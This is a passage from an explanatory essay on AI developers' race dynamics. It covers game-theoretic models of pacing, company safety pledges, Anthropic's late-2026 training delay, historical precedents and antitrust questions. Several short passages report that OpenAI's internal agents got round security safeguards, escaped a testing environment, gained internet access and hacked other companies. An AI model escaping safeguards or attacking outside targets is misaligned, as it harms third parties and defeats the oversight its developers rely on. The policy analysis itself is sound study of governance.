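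A common fear is that if one developer slows down, its rivals will speed up. In the model, whether they do depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company is worth without it, and by slowing down if it is worth more. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so the paper doesn't settle which way rivals would respond.

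The model also leaves out revenue from customers and harm to anyone outside the three companies. Counting the public's losses would strengthen the case for slowing down. Each developer picks one pace and keeps to it, so none can react to a surprise the way the players did in the racing experiments.

### What companies promised to do about careless rivals

Anthropic's first safety framework was close to a promise of unilateral restraint. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a September 2023 commitment not to train or deploy AI capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The 2023 policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

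The exceptions then grew. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted protective measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the danger had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

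The argument that one company's lax safeguards would add little to the danger is another form of the hazard externality. If three companies all reason this way, none of them keeps its safeguards. One careless release is then enough to loosen the rules at every company with a clause that allows this reasoning.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. In an interview quoted by Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends security strong enough to stop theft by the most capable states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and close monitoring of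 its AI development, but doesn't promise to reach that standard.

Anthropic also aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. This is a reasonable offer in a stag hunt, but it has no effect until somebody can verify what the others are doing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has lasted longer. In a 2026 document about its legal obligations, OpenAI still calls it the foundation of its approach.

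To justify the change, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Gan's model supports only part of this. In the model, a developer that slows down alone lowers the risk, but it sacrifices a lot and achieves much less than a common rule would. Anthropic's conclusion requires an assumption the model lacks, such as a careful company whose safety research protects everyone and depends on access to the most capable AI. That may well be true of Anthropic, but any frontier developer can make the same claim about itself.

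In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no company's safety pledge was worth much. Anthropic's own policy gives them some support. In it, the company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it.

### Anthropic's slowdown in November 2026

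Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway, postponing pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

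Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

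Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down that autumn. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got round security safeguards and gained internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, whereas Anthropic presented its delay as a precaution.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay achieves far less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the effect at two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

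| Anthropic's step | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a takeoff forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The results are medians with wide uncertainty.

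Amodei and Lifland reach such different figures partly because they measure different things. Amodei compares the calendar time lost with the gap between companies. Lifland estimates how much later dangerous AI arrives, and most of the work leading to it continues during the delay. Researchers can still improve existing models through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or carry out tasks, and can look for better training methods to use once pretraining resumes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this build-up of unused progress an overhang, which lets a company catch up quickly when a limit ends. They think post-training alone might turn today's models into superhuman AI researchers.

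If Lifland is right, Anthropic also lost less of its lead by delaying than Amodei implies, because a company that can catch up quickly does not end up six weeks further behind. It may still lose sales while customers wait.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new generation of AI. Researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, so they lose much less than 14 days. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait would delay research by a little over two days, and twelve waits would delay it by about four weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and a rival without one could reach the same milestones first.

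Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much such delays reduce the risk. If one of three developers actually arrived six weeks later, the 75 per cent risk would fall by about one percentage point, compared with less than a tenth of a point for a three-day delay.

These estimates leave out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model, which would matter even if dangerous AI arrived no later. Moving more than 100 people to safety work indefinitely may also do more than the delay, though nobody has published an estimate. Outsiders have little way of checking any of this. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway.

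Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record less than two weeks before it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed the delay because they expected it to do the company little harm. Still, the rise suggests that a company can slow down slightly without alarming its shareholders.

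### The Race to the Top

Anthropic has another reason to think its own conduct matters. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", a company at the frontier improves the whole industry by example. Other developers can adopt its published safety techniques. Its reputation attracts talented people, so competitors copy its practices to win them back. Its published risk analyses also help the public hold every company to account.

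Amodei's evidence comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy involves a tension, because leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

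Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this tension defeats the strategy. He thinks Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that the standards it spreads are far too low to justify this. He points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but believes the company would have less influence there. Mowshowitz also slightly doubts the recruitment story, since applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

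Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, Nolan reports, and some argue that it has made the race worse by pushing the industry closer to AI that improves itself. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on developing such AI.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defends staying in the race as a bet. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops and the competitor carries on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 points. But this comparison leaves out any effect Anthropic's presence has on those chances. If competition from Anthropic made everyone hurry, and the chance of a good outcome fell to 55 per cent even when Anthropic won, the world would be better off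 without it in the race. The bet also depends on Anthropic actually being safer, and a competitor that believed itself safer would race for the same reason.

Even if one developer's example led all of them to put five times as much compute into safety, Gan's model would still give a 53.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, because nothing would limit their speed. Setting an example works best for practices that rivals can copy without falling behind, such as publishing risk reports or sharing a safety technique, but a rival that copies a slowdown loses ground to everyone who doesn't. Amodei's recruitment story doesn't show that example can overcome that disadvantage, and his essay asks for a law that would slow every company.

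## When competitors can restrain each other without a government

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But it can speed up again at any time, so those rivals have to consider how it will respond to what they do. If competitors expect to face each other for years, the prospect of a renewed race can hold all of them back without a law or a contract.

### The threat of racing again

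In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both companies slow down, 1 if both race and 0 for slowing alone. If they play once, both race. Suppose instead that they play every year and each follows a rule called a grim trigger, slowing down until the other races and then racing forever. A company that races first gains 2 that year, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later year, because both then race and it gets 1 instead of 3.

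The truce holds if the later losses outweigh the gain. Let *d* be the value of a payoff next year compared with the same payoff today, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the competition will be over by then. The losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain of 2 whenever *d* is above 0.5. Slower detection requires a higher *d*, because the cheat collects the extra 2 every year until the rival notices. The threshold rises to 0.71 if the rival takes two years to notice, and to 0.79 if it takes three.

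The threat of a race next year does not deter a company that expects this year's advance to put it beyond its rivals' reach. Under a grim trigger, one misread signal would start a permanent race. The threat also makes a truce possible but doesn't guarantee one, because if each company expects the other to race every year, both will.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research can handle capability up to a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

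No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because the AI already in use remains risky until safety research catches up. In this model, pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

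A firm's profit rises by *a* for each unit of its own capability and falls by *b* for each unit of its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. If both firms gain one unit, each firm's profit rises by *a* − *b*.

The lower threshold comes from comparing what happens when both firms race with what happens when both pace. Racing makes both firms faster by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm prefers racing and pacing can't last.

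The upper threshold applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to *g*, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*a* but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress is the same either way, so *b* drops out. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*, the leader is better off slowing for a while.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows the value of all future profits per unit of current profit, using the discount rate of 3 from Fudenberg and Koh's example. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

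| Effective hazard | Both race for ever | Both pace | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would have the same value as under the real, changing hazard. The last column compares only constant racing and pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh don't rule out other patterns of behaviour.

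The worked example, at 0.9, falls in the middle row. One firm is on the threshold and leads its rival by 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety research while the rival keeps racing, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time, and the leader then starts racing again. This strategy, which gives up the lead for a short period of safety, is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so a leader that expects its rival never to slow down will race too.

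If the rival stops racing once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the same formulas. Slowing down risks a loss of 0.005 for a gain of 0.025, so it is the better bet if the leader sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that the rival will stop racing. As in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up very little speed. A constant hazard of 0.3, which produced a race in the table, would rule out constant racing at this *g*. But in Gan's model, developers raced harder when safety research was more effective. The results differ because safety research makes every speed less risky in Gan's model, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the maximum risk-free speed. Which model is closer to reality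 depends on whether any speed of AI development is free of risk, and nobody has measured that.

Mutual restraint is also easier to start early, because two level firms that are already above the threshold must go through a dangerous pause before they can pace safely. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, roughly as long as a joint race would take to raise their profits by 13 per cent. If it would take longer, both keep racing. The AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment in July suggest that the early stage may have passed.

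Some of the model's simplifications make restraint easier. There are only two firms, and neither can ever win the race, so the threat to race again always remains effective. Another simplification makes restraint harder, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

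AI companies use models internally before they release them, and outsiders may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by making a firm's capability visible only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival can't close because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, keeping the truce is worth 0.400. Breaking it is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if the rival never notices. The two choices are equal if the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice. At a hazard of 0.6, that lag is only 0.09, so a truce that is only slightly better than racing needs almost instant detection. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

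Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside organisation such as METR track it. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster rose when teams knew each other's capability, but the teams in their model chose a safety level once and could not respond to what they learned. Knowledge helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms keep adjusting, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rivals to respond.

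The version with the lag understates one danger because it leaves out disasters that a model could cause before its release. Models can do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies.

### What self-governing communities have that AI firms lack

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share a fishery, pasture or irrigation system without exhausting it. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many groups that managed this without a government or a private owner taking over. Economists had expected that, without one or the other, such users would behave like the fish farmers in Alexander's example.

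At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. Over about ten years, they worked out a system for taking turns. They listed sites spaced so that no net would block the next, and each September they draw lots for starting sites. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. The system is easy to enforce because anyone who takes a good site out of turn meets the fisher assigned to it that day.

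Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share and failed ones tended to lack. A later review of 91 studies found good support for them, mostly in cases involving natural resources. Few of the eight features are present among AI developers.

| Ostrom's condition | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries on who takes part | Partly: only a few companies lead, but Chinese developers stand outside any US arrangement |
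| Rules that suit local conditions | No: the companies have agreed no measure of pace |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Companies can, but the public cannot |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Beginning, with outside evaluators inside Anthropic |
| Penalties that start small and grow | No: the main threat is a renewed race |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No |
| A government that lets users organise themselves | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
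| Layers of organisation for large systems | Proposed only |

The lack of small penalties is a serious weakness. In Ostrom's cases, a first offence often brought a small fine or an awkward conversation, which showed everyone that the rule still applied. AI companies can only ignore a breach or start racing again. A developer that suspected a rival of a minor breach would probably overlook it, and the rival could then try a larger one.

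Fishers could also learn from mistakes, because they would see a bad season before the fish were gone. If an AI disaster is as final as the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies cannot spend ten years finding rules that work. And the fishers of Alanya suffered most of the harm from their own failures, whereas most of the people an AI disaster would harm own no share in an AI company.

### The pause before Asilomar

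Scientists have restrained a race among themselves at least once. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some colleagues feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg and including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

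The pause lasted about seven months, and no breach of it has come to light. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants.

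Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skill to do the work, and their leaders knew each other. The letter covered only a narrow set of experiments, so scientists had other research to do, and it set an end point, so they knew they would not have to wait forever. Many also expected politicians to step in if scientists did nothing.

The way scientists earn rewards probably mattered as much. Biologists become famous by publishing, and nobody could publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it, so breaking the pause in secret would have been almost pointless. An AI company, by contrast, can use a hidden model to write code, design its next model or find customers.

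Money also played little part in 1974. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the new methods, was founded two years later. A small breach came as soon as there was a valuable prize. In early 1977, when several laboratories were competing to copy the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

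The original fears proved largely exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. A seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for finding that out. A pause in AI development would require a much larger one, and shared caution alone would not sustain it.

### From the July statement to the September plan

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown, and signing did not commit their employers to anything.

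The signatories included senior people such as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, along with Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh counted 1,386 signatories by mid-September. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the statement would help to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt because a company that is willing to slow down still needs to know that others are willing, and that they know it is willing too.

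On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps. In the first, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

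Amodei gave two reasons for the timing. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents in the OpenAI incident had worked together to attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals responded the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30, and at seven in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. None of the three specified a speed, a date or a penalty in his endorsement.

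Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, embedding evaluators shortens the lag before a rival finds out about a hidden race, but only if the evaluators are allowed to tell someone outside the company what they see.

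David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Their response would be a fair test of their sincerity, but weak evidence about whether the danger is real. A company in the middle row of the table would refuse to slow down against a rival committed to racing, yet still sincerely prefer that both slow down.

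The government responded with a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

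Compared with Ostrom's list, the accord adds monitoring but no penalties, and it sets no limit on pace for the monitors to check. By late November, Amodei had reported that embedded evaluators were working at Anthropic. The companies had not announced a joint limit on pace, and Anthropic's delay that month was its own decision.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

US antitrust law gave the companies one reason to hesitate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The section applies only to agreements, so companies that watch each other and separately decide to slow down usually break no law, even if each is counting on the others to do the same. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires only such separate decisions. Companies that compare release plans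 or settle on a common speed face a much greater legal risk.

Amodei saw the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly in public on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

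The plaintiffs have to show that Amodei and the three rivals who praised his essay made an agreement, which may be difficult because none of the three specified a speed. If they can, a 1978 Supreme Court decision helps them. The Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' rule against members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Shared safety standards and testing are easier to defend than an agreement meant only to slow everyone down, because courts usually weigh how much shared standards and testing help competition against how much they restrict it.

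Lawyers disagree about whether that calls for a new exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether such cooperation needed special protection.

### The cartel objection

The deeper objection is that legal suspicion of such agreements is justified, because companies can gain from a joint slowdown even if AI is perfectly safe. In the contest for a prize of 100, two companies that halved their spending were each 12.5 better off, though the contest involved no danger. Leading AI companies spend enormous sums competing with each other, and an agreement to slow down would let them keep their customers while spending less.

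Critics from both parties have made this argument. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) quotes the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "narrow waiver".

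The critics can point to 1969, when the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperative research. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Their agreement slowed technology that would have protected the public, and outsiders took years to find out.

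Critics suspect that companies want a joint slowdown to save on development costs. One reply draws on Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a joint slowdown falls apart when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, because each firm earns more by racing. If companies do keep one up, that suggests they really fear a disaster. But the model leaves out development costs. With those included, a slowdown could be profitable even without any danger.

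A better reply is that a limit applying only at the frontier helps smaller rivals, whereas a cartel of leading companies has to keep them out or lose customers to them. Companies behind the frontier can keep going at full speed and catch up. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level. Incumbents would gain much more from a rule that also slowed the followers, or from safety requirements too expensive for a small company to meet. Embedded evaluators could have that effect if every start-up had to pay for a team of them.

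The terms of an agreement are therefore a better guide to whether it will act as a cartel than the motives of the people who propose it. An agreement that covers only the most dangerous work, leaves prices and customers alone, lets newcomers advance and ends on a fixed date would work poorly as a cartel. Public reports by outside monitors would help prevent a repeat of the carmakers' case. Such terms reduce the risk of abuse but do not remove it, because companies that meet regularly to discuss safety can also use those meetings to collude.

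Huamani reports that the people suing the companies accept a company's right to slow down on its own and don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. The Staffordshire potters similarly asked Parliament for a law. Companies that obey a statute haven't made an agreement with each other, so nobody has grounds to sue them for it under the Sherman Act.

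## Choosing what a law on developers should limit

A law can bind every developer at once, but developers will shift their effort to whatever it doesn't limit. Factory owners, for example, responded to shorter working hours by speeding up their machines. Lawmakers can instead change the rules that make being first so valuable. Economists have worked out in detail how to do this for the race among firms that trade shares by computer.

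### A race over microseconds

In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made the cable obsolete, and trading firms now compete over millionths of a second.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the way exchanges match orders. Most exchanges trade continuously and process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose five equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them is offering to sell at £10.01. News then reaches all five at the same moment and makes the share worth £10.05. The seller sends a message to cancel its offer, while the other four send orders to buy at the old price. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the seller has a four-in-five chance of losing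 4p a share. A firm that was a microsecond faster than the others would be first, so every firm keeps paying for speed. Firms that quote prices cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

The proposed remedy is a frequent batch auction. An exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. A firm that gets news a tenth of a millisecond early can use that advantage only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, the fast firms that want the outdated offer must bid against each other, pushing the price up towards £10.05. Firms can still be as fast as they like, but they gain little by paying for more speed.

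An exchange's usual records leave out orders that arrive too late, so measuring the cost of the race required data on the losers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange that included these failed orders. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports that the sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, and a race typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. The average prize was about £2, and six firms won more than 80 per cent of the races.

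The races cost investors about £4 on a trade of £100,000. Ending them would cut the trading costs that come from these price gaps by 17 per cent. Extended to stock markets worldwide, the estimate is about $5 billion a year, though it is based on data from one exchange in one autumn.

Exchanges have made only limited use of the remedy. Cboe, an exchange operator, has run batch auctions alongside continuous trading in Europe since 2015 and in the United States since 2022. But Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every five seconds, with continuous trading in 2020. Budish and colleagues also presented their case to the US futures regulator. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (2023), Budish still thought that adoption might take a push from regulators.

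Budish's explanation is that an exchange that switched alone would win business, but its rivals would copy it and compete the profits away. The exchanges would also lose the money they make from selling fast connections, which is more than $1 billion a year in the US. So they can all hold back from switching, as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can keep a truce, except that here the public pays for it. The cost to investors on each trade is too small for them to campaign about, while a few trading firms have a lot to lose from reform.

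AI has no central exchange whose rules a regulator could rewrite. The company that gets ahead attracts customers and investors, and can use its model to build the next one. Most proposals therefore limit what developers do, and they differ in what an inspector would have to measure.

### A temporary pause

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, starting with a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. One way to enforce the ban is to require companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. Any large training run would then break the rule, so an auditor would only have to confirm that the chips were serving customers or standing idle.

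Companies could prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The delay lasts as long as the pause, but foreign competition limits how long one country can maintain the pause. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models.

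Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader's comment on its blog gives reasons to doubt this. The Defense Production Act is a wartime mobilisation law meant to increase factory production, and judges might not let a president use it to limit what data centres do. An ordinary regulation often takes 12 to 24 months to write, and a single judge can then suspend it. Congress could avoid some of these problems by passing a new law, if it were willing.

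### Minimum shares of compute

A rule on how companies divide their compute would let training continue at a slower pace. The AI Futures Project suggests giving at least 70 per cent to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check the figures.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects mix the two. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would fund all of the work and give the benefits to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would start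 with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

The customer share has a loophole too. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. To close it, the law would have to ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a simpler version. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and no company could use more than 15 per cent of its compute for capability research. The company in their example uses 64 per cent. They estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year.

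A cut of more than three quarters delays progress by only about a year because companies keep adding chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 per cent of it will equal the original 64 per cent after about 13 months. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. If that is right, a fixed share would delay progress once, and progress would then continue at the old rate. To keep progress slower, the permitted share would have to keep shrinking.

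Forecasters also disagree about how much compute matters. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to get through takeoff, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. In Gan's model of the race, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the same cut would slow research only about threefold.

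A regulator who wants more safety research must decide where the compute should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who limits both how much service customers lose and how long any advance may be delayed. Under the baseline limits, taking compute from customers and spending it early on safety cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best tested rule that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. In Gan's model of the race, slowing research made by far the largest difference, but the common rule could delay AI by years. If a regulator can't accept a long delay, reserving at least 70 per cent of compute for customers may protect the wrong share.

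### A waiting period

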